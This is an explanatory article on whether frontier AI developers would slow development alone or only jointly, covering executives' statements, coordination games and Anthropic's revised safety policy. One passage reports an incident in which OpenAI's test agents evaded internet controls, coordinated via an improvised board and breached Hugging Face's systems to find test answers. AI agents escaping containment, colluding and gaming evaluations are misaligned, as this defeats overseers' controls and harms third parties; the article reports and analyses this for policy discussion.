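# Would AI developers slow down alone, or only if everyone does?

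## What is the difference between backing a joint slowdown and slowing down alone?

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In September 2026 several of their leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, said publicly that AI development needs to slow down. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, any of these companies could in theory slow development of its own models at any time, but the industry's proposals depend on mutual action and, to an extent, on government.

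A developer that backs a joint slowdown offers to slow down if named rivals do the same (conditional support). A developer that slows down alone does so with no assurance that anyone will follow (unilateral restraint). A company can offer conditional support for years without ever slowing down alone. Whether that is hypocritical depends on whether it would slow down if its rivals did, and nobody can tell that from its conduct while they are all still racing.

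### Slowing, pausing and self-improvement

A slowdown, or "pacing", makes AI capabilities improve more slowly but does not stop them from improving. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and Altman said on social media that progress would still be rapid, but slower than it could be. A slowdown would also leave existing products available. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT or Claude exactly as they do today.

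A pause stops a defined activity for a period, or until some condition holds, but people use the word for very different things. An open letter of March 2023 asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal of October 2026 for a stop of perhaps ten years, which would rest on replacing today's chips with ones that run existing models but cannot practically train new ones. When Anthropic put off one stage of training its next model, UA.News ran the headline *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei announced that delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and in the same essay called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". These positions are consistent if "pause" means stopping AI development as a whole.

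Much of the worry about speed concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models. Amodei says that this has begun across the industry, including at Anthropic. In the "full" version, which has not arrived, an AI builds its successor without human involvement. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes his proposal for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. If each model speeds up the making of the next, a developer that waits a month alone may fall behind by more than a month.

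Many of the later statements refer to an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, under controls that should have kept them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls, left one another messages on an improvised board and searched for the test's answers in outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood Research, which investigated with the evaluation group METR, reported that about 1,200 agents were on the board and 700 joined the attack. On 20 July OpenAI traced the breach to its own tests, and it said so publicly the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face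 breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several earlier warning signs. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and delayed its frontier training runs. Amodei thought that a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could have caused a catastrophe, and that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

### What a developer wants, would do and says

People arguing about a slowdown often confuse what a developer wants, what it will do given its rivals' behaviour, and what it says in public. A company may sincerely want everyone to slow down but keep racing because its rivals do, or it may publicly praise a slowdown it doesn't intend to join.

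In July, 1,386 people at frontier companies signed the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and they asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing the whole frontier. The statement expresses a wish for the option of a joint slowdown and explains why companies race in the meantime, but it commits no company to anything. The signatories also said that the tools do not yet exist, so whether developers are able to slow down together is a separate question from whether they are willing to. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes there for himself, uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer and restrain development when safety requires it.

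The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Amodei blurs what he wants with what he would do. Amodei argues against a pause on three grounds: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. Only the first depends on what rivals do, so in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. Mowshowitz presumes Amodei's answer is no. If he is right, Amodei supports a joint slowdown but not a joint pause, and even full cooperation from China would not change that.

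### Four outcomes and four types of developer

If a developer's rivals are treated as a block, there are four possible outcomes: all slow down, only the developer slows, only its rivals slow, or all race. If only the developer slows, it loses ground to its rivals, and Rodriguez lists customers, investors and the best researchers among the losses. If only the rivals slow, the developer gains these instead.

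The developer's behavior is determined by whether it would rather join the others or pull ahead when they slow down, and whether it would rather slow down alone or race when they race. Whether it prefers everyone slowing down to everyone racing determines if it would accept a deal that bound all developers, including itself. For now, we need only the order of its preferences, not the size of the gains and losses.

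| Type | Outcomes from best to worst | If the others slow | If the others race | Offered a binding deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows regardless | All slow; only others slow; only I slow; all race | Slows | Slows | Accepts |
| Slows if others do | All slow; only others slow; all race; only I slow | Slows | Races | Accepts |
| Wants only others to slow | Only others slow; all slow; all race; only I slow | Races | Races | Accepts |
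| Races regardless | Only others slow; all race; all slow; only I slow | Races | Races | Refuses |

Other orders can produce the same behaviour; these are the simplest. (The table leaves out a contrarian that races when the rest slow and slows when the rest race, a pattern that game theorists call Chicken.)

A developer that will slow down if others do and one that wants only others to slow down differ in how they rank their top two outcomes. The first would rather join a slowdown than pull ahead while others slow, and the second would rather pull ahead. If every developer has the first ranking, they are in an assurance game and need confidence in one another. If every developer has the second, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Confidence then makes matters worse, because a developer that trusts the others to slow down will pull ahead, and only an agreement with penalties will hold.

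While rivals race, though, the two behave identically, and both have good reason to call for a joint slowdown. A developer that races regardless can make the same call, since doing so doesn't commit it to anything. So a company that calls for a joint slowdown and keeps racing has shown only that it won't slow down alone. To learn more, an observer would have to see what it does when a rival slows down or when someone offers it a binding deal.

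The strategy of slowing down regardless of what others do is called SURA in the current debate, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, expands as "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander opposes it and Mowshowitz defends it. But a developer's type can change. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop", and he attaches no condition about rivals. On his account, Anthropic would slow down regardless if the danger looked great enough, but at the danger he sees now, much of its restraint depends on what others do. The same company can also hold different types at once, because its type depends on how it views a particular risk and a particular step.

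### Four blanks in a conditional promise

"I would slow if others did" is a commitment only if the speaker says who must join, what would slow, by how much, and what proof would be enough.

How hard it is to arrange a joint slowdown depends heavily on who must take part. Amodei's September plan has one step for companies in democratic countries and a separate, harder one for agreement with authoritarian governments. Shengjia Zhao, in a comment published with the employees' statement, says that pacing works only if it is international. A handful of chief executives could meet a condition that covers only American companies, perhaps with some help from the government on competition law, but they could not meet one that includes China on their own.

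Two developers could each keep a promise to "slow" without restricting any of the same work, because the promise might cover the training of new models, their use in research, or their release. Anthropic's delay applies to pretraining, the long and costly stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Smaller-scale research continues meanwhile and, as UA.News reports from the notes to Amodei's essay, will make up some but not all of the lost time. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman calling for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", which would cap capability without necessarily slowing development.

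The delays on offer range from days to a decade. Anthropic has set itself a trial waiting period of 14 days, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. In his September essay, he reckoned that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if the time were well spent. Repeated six-week delays would take a long time to add up to that.

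A joint slowdown also needs a way to verify that each developer is complying. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's staff and systems, and calls this the key step for verifying any pacing commitment. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, raises a problem that better access may not solve. A company that makes a conditional promise must act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, and companies seldom act on such evidence. He concludes that a conditional pause is not always easier to get from a company than an unconditional one, contrary to the usual assumption that the conditional promise asks less of it.

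As a hypothetical example, Anthropic could pledge to keep a new frontier model out of capabilities research for 90 days if OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each do the same and evaluators inside each company confirm it. These details would let outsiders catch a company breaking the pledge, which would be impossible without them. But a developer that wants only others to slow down can set a condition that will never be met, by naming a rival that will not join or a standard of proof that nobody can meet.

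### Hard cases

Some of what developers have done, such as asking for a law, fits neither category neatly. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes Amodei's argument that only a legal mandate can ensure universal compliance. However strongly he words it, such a request counts as support for a joint slowdown, because the company gives up nothing until a law makes every developer do the same. The request also fits a developer that wants only others to slow down, since that developer still prefers everyone slowing to everyone racing and knows that promises alone, including its own, would not hold. Anthropic goes beyond asking for a law, because it now waits 14 days without one. The gap between that and 60 or 90 days roughly measures how much of its restraint depends on others. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents even the voluntary wait as an experiment, with no permanent commitment.

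A developer may also slow by less than its lead. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nobody promised to follow, so the delay is unilateral restraint. But a company that is three months ahead and waits six weeks is still ahead. It has used up part of its lead but has not yet faced the outcome it fears, in which it slows and the others pass it. Scott Alexander's "plan C" makes this a strategy in which the more careful companies build as large a lead as they can, use it for safety work, and release just before the others catch up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that the plan amounts to plain racing because it starts with accelerating. He has a point about the phase when the lead is being built. But a pure racer would not use up a lead it already had, though every type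 in the table except the last might.

Matching a rival's step is easier to classify. Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators with no assurance that anyone else would, and Altman then called it a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic acted unilaterally, and OpenAI acted like a developer that slows down if others do, although admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, and nobody can say whether OpenAI would have moved first. Irving's preferred pause relies on the hope that others will match it. One company announces that it has stopped capabilities research, moves the staff to safety and product work, and resumes training if the others do not pause too. The trial is unilateral restraint, because the company stops with no assurance that others will follow, but whether the pause continues after the trial depends on them. The company can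 lose at most the time the trial takes, so a developer that would never stop for good might still agree to one.

A developer that pauses after its own accident also meets the definition of unilateral restraint. OpenAI delayed its training runs after the Hugging Face incident and did not make the delay conditional on what rivals did. But a company whose test agents have just broken into another firm's servers has strong reason to stop and repair its controls, and even a developer determined to race would probably do so. A delay that no accident prompted is better evidence of willingness to slow down, and Amodei specifically said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's. OpenAI's conduct over the summer is harder to interpret. According to Rodriguez, it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because a new model, Astra, had turned out to be extremely good at hacking, which would have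 been a reason to pause even without the break-in. But OpenAI cited both the incident and Astra's abilities as grounds for its stricter safeguards, and the two came within weeks of each other.

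## What have the developers' leaders said they would do, and on what conditions?

Frontier developers were proposing joint slowdowns long before September 2026. In May 2023, two months after the open letter that asked for a six-month pause, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested two ways to coordinate the leading projects. Governments could set up one large project for them to join, or everyone could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability "to a certain rate per year". A new international body, which OpenAI compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency, would back the agreement by inspecting any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, requiring audits and restricting deployment. OpenAI largely explained who must join and what would count as proof, but it put no number on the rate. It suggested that, until the body existed, companies could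 voluntarily adopt some of the measures the body might one day require.

OpenAI was vaguer when it returned to the subject in November 2025. According to *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025), the company wanted safety research to inform decisions such as whether to slow development while people study systems capable of recursive self-improvement. It also asked frontier labs to agree on "mechanisms to reduce race dynamics". Its example was a common standard for testing whether developers can control their models, which would not by itself slow development.

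### Davos, January 2026

Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, spoke together at Davos in January 2026. Amodei thought AI might be better than humans at everything within one or two years, while Hassabis expected that to take five to ten. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis says it might be good to have "a slightly slower pace" than even he was predicting, so that society could get this right, but that this would require some coordination. When Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's timeline, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told him he could just slow down.

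He replied that he couldn't slow down, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. But he said that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the only competition left would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out". The Business Times' *The lab leaders want to slow down on AI* also quotes him saying a slower pace "would be better for the world".

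Amodei's condition is unusual because it doesn't require China's agreement. The US government could meet the first half by blocking chip sales to China. The second half is a deal with Hassabis, which would leave OpenAI, Meta and xAI free to carry on. Taken literally, moving from Amodei's timeline to Hassabis's would add at least three years, far more than Amodei has asked for since. But he was expressing a wish in conversation, and he did not promise that Anthropic would slow down once the chip sales stopped.

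Hassabis went further in an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, which Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) dates to 20 January. She asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. "I think so," he said. He said he had always hoped that as human-level AI came near, the best scientists would take the final steps together, in something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the whole world agreed on at least some minimum standards.

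This is among the clearest "I would if everyone did" answers from a chief executive, but it has limits. Chang supplied the condition, and she asked what he would advocate, which commits him to less than saying what he would do. The joint laboratory he described would continue the research under different management. He also asked for less as he spoke, moving from everyone pausing to everyone accepting minimum standards. If international cooperation failed, he said, he would fall back on the leading companies working together on safety and security.

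### The campaigns for a public commitment

Guido Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic during the hunger strikes of September 2025, for 30 days according to Futurism. On 21 March 2026, a group called Stop the AI Race marched on the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its organiser wrote beforehand in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (Trazzi, 2026) that about 140 people would ask each chief executive to say publicly whether the company would stop building new frontier models if all its major rivals "credibly" did so too. He noted that the march came after Anthropic had removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy. He told reporters in ABC7 News' *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* that he thought the conditional pause could be enforced once everyone had agreed to it.

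The marchers did not target Google DeepMind because, as Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424*, Hassabis had "already informally agreed to something like this in principle". Hassabis's answer to Chang fits that description. Alexander wrote that Anthropic had expressed interest but that its new policy made no explicit commitment. He found the request reasonable, but thought a mutual pause so unlikely that the protests would do more to raise awareness than to bring one about.

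The writer Robin Sloan joined another march on 11 July and admired how simple its demand was. According to Sloan (2026), *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the demand was that every major lab's chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier model development if all the others credibly do the same. This specifies who must join (every major lab) and what must stop (all frontier model development). It does not specify how long the pause would last, and the only standard of proof it gives is the word "credibly".

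A chief executive who agrees to stop if every rival does gives up nothing until they all have, so his agreement is weak evidence of anything. A refusal is more informative because it suggests that he would rather pull ahead while the others stand still, or that he thinks stopping is a mistake even if everyone does it. He may instead doubt that anyone could verify a stop, but then he could say so. In *Michael Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi announced a follow-up protest and argued that a chief executive who says what he "expects" to do has not committed himself to doing it. This time Trazzi also named China among those who would have to stop.

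### June and July 2026

Amodei published a long policy essay in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the cooperation he proposes as mainly an alliance of like-minded democracies, which would use supply chains and export controls to cut themselves off from autocracies. This is close to what he had said at Davos, that democracies would make the agreement and hold everyone else back by other means.

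In July, the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support tools for pacing the whole frontier. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Amodei, his co-founders Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan, and OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, among the signatories. Anthropic also endorsed the statement as a company, saying that its research on recursive self-improvement, published the month before, pointed to the need for "tools to deliberately pace the frontier" so that society can prepare. Supporting the creation of these tools falls well short of promising to use them. Still, a chief executive's signature is harder to disown than an employee's, and Amodei had now signed a statement that competition keeps companies from slowing alone.

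Hassabis made a more concrete proposal that month. According to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*, he wanted the United States to set up a standards body, and developers would share new models with it 30 days before launch. If it found major risks, the frontier labs could coordinate a "slowdown". Boston 25 News adds that he modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, and that industry would probably have to pay for it so that it could afford good staff and large-scale tests.

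In January Hassabis wanted the whole world to take part, but by July he was content to start with an American institution. The trigger had also changed, and under the July plan nobody would slow down until a test found something alarming. A check 30 days before launch is late if the main worry is recursive self-improvement, since a developer can use a model to build its successor without ever launching it.

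### Amodei's three steps, 12 September

A few days before Amodei's September essay, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, published the company's position. He said OpenAI would work with other frontier labs, with or without government support, and push for international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", as Boston 25 News quotes him. He accepted that this might mean slower progress in capabilities. He did not say what finding would justify a slowdown or who would make that finding.

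Amodei's essay proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators. They check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and alone, and called on governments to require it of the others.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". This needs the whole industry, and for some forms of it, where the law stands in the way, the support of government.
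3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic acted alone on the step that makes a slowdown verifiable, but the steps that would limit the pace itself all depend on others acting. That order makes sense if a developer mainly distrusts its rivals, because somebody has to let the inspectors in first. It also suits a developer that wants to look cooperative without losing much, and we can't tell from the essay which of these describes Anthropic. Amodei did name something he was unwilling to give up. He wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

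He says he did not want this in 2023 because a pause then "made little sense", as nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world, and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying them for alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from today's models about how AI goes wrong, so each month of delay would improve safety more than it would have then. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a badly behaved swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

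I think the argument works for alignment research but less well for everything else. Amodei himself lists a second use for the time, letting the public deliberate about how society should use AI. People could have done that in 2023, regardless of what models could do then. Governments could also have used a delay to build the inspection bodies that OpenAI was proposing that May.

For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements between governments by how hard they would be to reach. The easiest, the Los Angeles Times reports, is a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, is harder. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement is harder still. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. He argued that a country would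 lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and that this might make everyone much safer. The hardest is a "full pacing, or even 'pause'", in which governments agree to substantially limit the overall rate of development.

### The replies

Altman answered, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. He expected pacing to slow progress because safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use) and monitoring have significant costs, but he thought they were well worth it. Under this approach, the developer does its safety work properly and accepts whatever delay results, without deciding in advance how much to slow down.

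Altman also attached fewer conditions than Amodei. According to the Los Angeles Times, he thought OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety, and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Later that month, The Tribune reports, he told the UN Security Council that developers should not train AI systems unless they could make a strong case that the systems would remain under human control. Read literally, this was a promise that OpenAI would hold back whenever it lacked such a case, whatever its rivals did. But he did not say who would judge whether a case was strong.

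Musk reposted the essay with the words "Dario is right" but added no details. He had been more specific in an interview with *The Economist* that summer. According to Boston 25 News, he doubted that government officials could judge whether a model was safe to release. He suggested that competitors review each new model for "a week or two" because they have an incentive to keep one another honest. Competitors do have that incentive, but they also have an incentive to delay a rival's launch.

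Hassabis replied the next day that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that "the details need working through", and he recalled his own proposal for a standards body (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). He did not repeat his January comments to Chang about a pause that everyone joined.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. He wrote that each lab has the responsibility and the incentive to "move at the pace required to train its models safely", and can do so on its own. He pointed to the "significant liability" that companies face if their models cause harm. His is the only stated position here that doesn't call for cooperation. It implies that a developer should slow down when safety requires it, whatever its rivals do. But the argument depends on companies having to pay for the harm they cause. Liability is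 a weak deterrent against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company before it could compensate the victims. It also gives a developer no reason to slow down to reduce risks that come from the race as a whole.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the developers their chips, similarly said that market forces were enough. Others accepted the goal but disliked a few companies setting the terms. Satya Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" on behalf of Microsoft, but wanted other countries and fields, including academia, to have a say. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected in the Los Angeles Times that "a handful of the most powerful labs based in one country" would decide how fast the technology should advance. Their complaint makes the first blank harder to fill, because a slowdown among five American companies is the easiest to arrange but also the one that everyone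 else has most reason to resent.

### 30 November

By late November both Anthropic and OpenAI were saying more about what an agreement should contain. Amodei's second essay sets out five principles for legislation covering companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them as follows:

1. Developers assess risks before they release a model, and also when they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. They disclose serious incidents.
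2. A government agency, or a third party that the government approves, tests and audits the models. If the risk to society is unacceptable, the authorities can block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company.
3. Developers must take in embedded evaluators.
4. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days becomes compulsory, and the regulator can extend it.
5. Models above certain levels of capability must meet matching standards of safety and security. If they don't, the authorities can block their training or deployment.

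Federal law would set a minimum, and in most areas states could set stricter rules. A company that complied could still be sued for failing to take reasonable care.

This is the most complete conditional offer any of the leaders has made. It would require every frontier developer under American law to take part, restrict training and internal use as well as release, specify how long the wait lasts, and have outsiders check compliance. Anthropic has also begun to act on some of it without being legally required to, by delaying its next model and trying a shorter wait. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) found the plan more detailed, and its limits more explicit, than proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but also reported that some critics thought the plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances.

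American law would not bind Chinese developers, whose progress Amodei gave at Davos as the reason he could not slow down. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the essay, Amodei argued ten months later, in November, that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. His third step still calls for coordination with Beijing, but he has loosened his condition so that the American part of the slowdown no longer has to wait for that coordination.

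OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* appeared a few hours later. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman propose two principles. One is to cap how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and to raise the cap as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They argue that people might lose control even of a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it. The other principle is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would depend on monitorability, or whether people can still reliably follow what a model is doing. The details come partly from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called on 22 November for developers to agree on shared measures of progress and on the monitoring improvements needed at each threshold, according to Anews'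 *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

OpenAI wants to define the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of eight means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely continuations, so a lower score is better. The company published its own scores over time as a first step towards a common measure. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki concedes that scores are hard to compare between labs and miss the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. The published scores also come from OpenAI's internal code, which outsiders cannot check. Rivals would need a better measure than this to trust a limit, although the other evaluations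 that OpenAI wants to use alongside it might help.

InfoCom also notes that OpenAI left open how the limits would be enforced and what governments would do. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" and admitted that it was "not a natural position for me to be excited about". OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep cautious developers from losing ground. In support, it said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other labs worked to comparable standards.

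### Would Amodei back a pause that everyone joined?

His statements have varied. At Davos he wished for several more years. In September he put a "pause" at the top of his list of international agreements, as the hardest to reach, but he did not call it a bad idea. In November he called a pause both infeasible and undesirable, and Mowshowitz presumes he would reject even one that included everybody.

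That is probably right, at least for now, since two of Amodei's three reasons against a pause do not depend on rivals. The agreement he described in September as a full pacing or pause would limit the *rate* of development, which is a slowdown, even if a drastic one. At Davos, he also wished for AI to arrive later. Neither remark supports stopping, so his November position may not be a change of mind. But that position means he could not honestly give the marchers the commitment they wanted, since they were asking about a pause.

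Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic ever lost its belief in safe AI doesn't depend on what rivals do, but its condition is very hard to meet. Anthropic would have to stop believing that safe AI is possible, and not yet knowing how to build it would not be enough. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would notice in time or follow through. OpenAI similarly says it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its own future, and it calls on every frontier lab to commit to the same. Altman's standard at the UN is stricter than both, because a developer that needs a strong case for safety before it trains a model has to stop if it is merely in doubt.

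The table gives the four blanks for the main statements. "Open" means that the speaker left the blank empty.

| Statement | Who must join | What slows | By how much | What proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2023 | The leading projects worldwide | Growth of frontier capability | A yearly rate, number open | Inspections and audits by an international body |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Every company and country | Frontier development, in a pause | Open | Open |
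| Amodei, January 2026 | China, or a ban on selling it chips; then Google DeepMind | The arrival of human-level AI | From 1–2 years away to 5–10 | An enforceable agreement, if China joins |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | Frontier labs, through a US standards body | Development, if tests find major risks | Open | Tests in the 30 days before launch |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Developers in democracies, then other governments | Improvement in capabilities | Open; even a year or two would help | Embedded evaluators |
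| Altman, September 2026 | Nobody, for a developer's own safety work | Progress in general | As much as the safety work costs | Safety cases, monitoring, embedded evaluators |
| Musk, September 2026 | Open | AI development in general | Open | Review by competitors, from his summer interview |
| Zuckerberg, September 2026 | Nobody | Each lab's own training | As much as safety requires | Each lab's own judgement, with liability behind it |
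| Amodei, November 2026 | Every frontier developer under US law | Use of new models to build the next; training or release without safeguards | 60–90 days per model, or until standards are met | Government-backed audits, embedded evaluators |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Other frontier labs | Progress past capability thresholds | Until safeguards are shown; thresholds open | Perplexity and other evaluations; monitorability first |

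## What do the developers' written safety policies say about rivals who do not stop?

In a frontier safety policy, a developer sets out in advance what it will do when its models become dangerous. It describes a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. It lists the safeguards it wants in place by then, such as filters that block such requests and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that let anyone with a copy run the trained model). It also explains what it will do if a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready. It can hold the model back whatever its rivals do, or make that decision depend on whether they hold back too.

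### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic said this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted by PC Gamer. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

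Anthropic's promise to stop always had an exception for rivals. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The 2024 and 2025 versions made the exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so endangered the world, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge how high that total was and press the US government to act. Still, Anthropic's default was to stop, and most readers took the policy as a promise to stop alone.

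By early 2026 the policy was close to being tested. On 10 February Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. On 24 February it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which omits the promise to pause.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused to add safeguards while others went ahead without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. One executive told TIME, as Semafor reported, that making unilateral commitments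 made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute for AI governance, gives a further reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have required Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause, so it had an incentive not to declare it. Any policy has this weakness if the company itself decides when such requirements apply. But Anthropic could have kept the requirements and let someone else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The new policy also preserves some of the incentive, since one of its new promises to delay applies only after Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses a threshold.

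Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, it plans to log all critical development work and have AI check the logs for threats, to run ambitious security projects, and to test its models' behaviour systematically. It recommends that the industry go much further, so that even a team backed by a leading state could not use a stolen model to cause a catastrophe, and even a company's chief executive could not get around its internal rules. Anthropic presents these recommendations as what would keep the risk reliably low, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", which means it may go ahead without them.

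Mowshowitz's strongest objection, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is that the new policy requires nothing before a release, so Anthropic "can just release things". Anthropic must still publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but the analysis need not reach any particular conclusion. GovAI worries that other developers will use the change to justify weakening their own policies.

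### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic put its remaining promises about rivals in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", which has been there since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). Its promises to delay concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The appendix covers three situations:

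- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has such a model, or will very soon, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- **All its close competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will then match or exceed their safeguards, and will delay until it can.
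- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at a similar cost or less. It will then make a significant effort to match it, whether or not any of its own models is highly capable, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The appendix contains no commitment for when a careless rival is close behind. A promise to slow down alone would matter most in that situation, which Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. For situations the appendix does not cover, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

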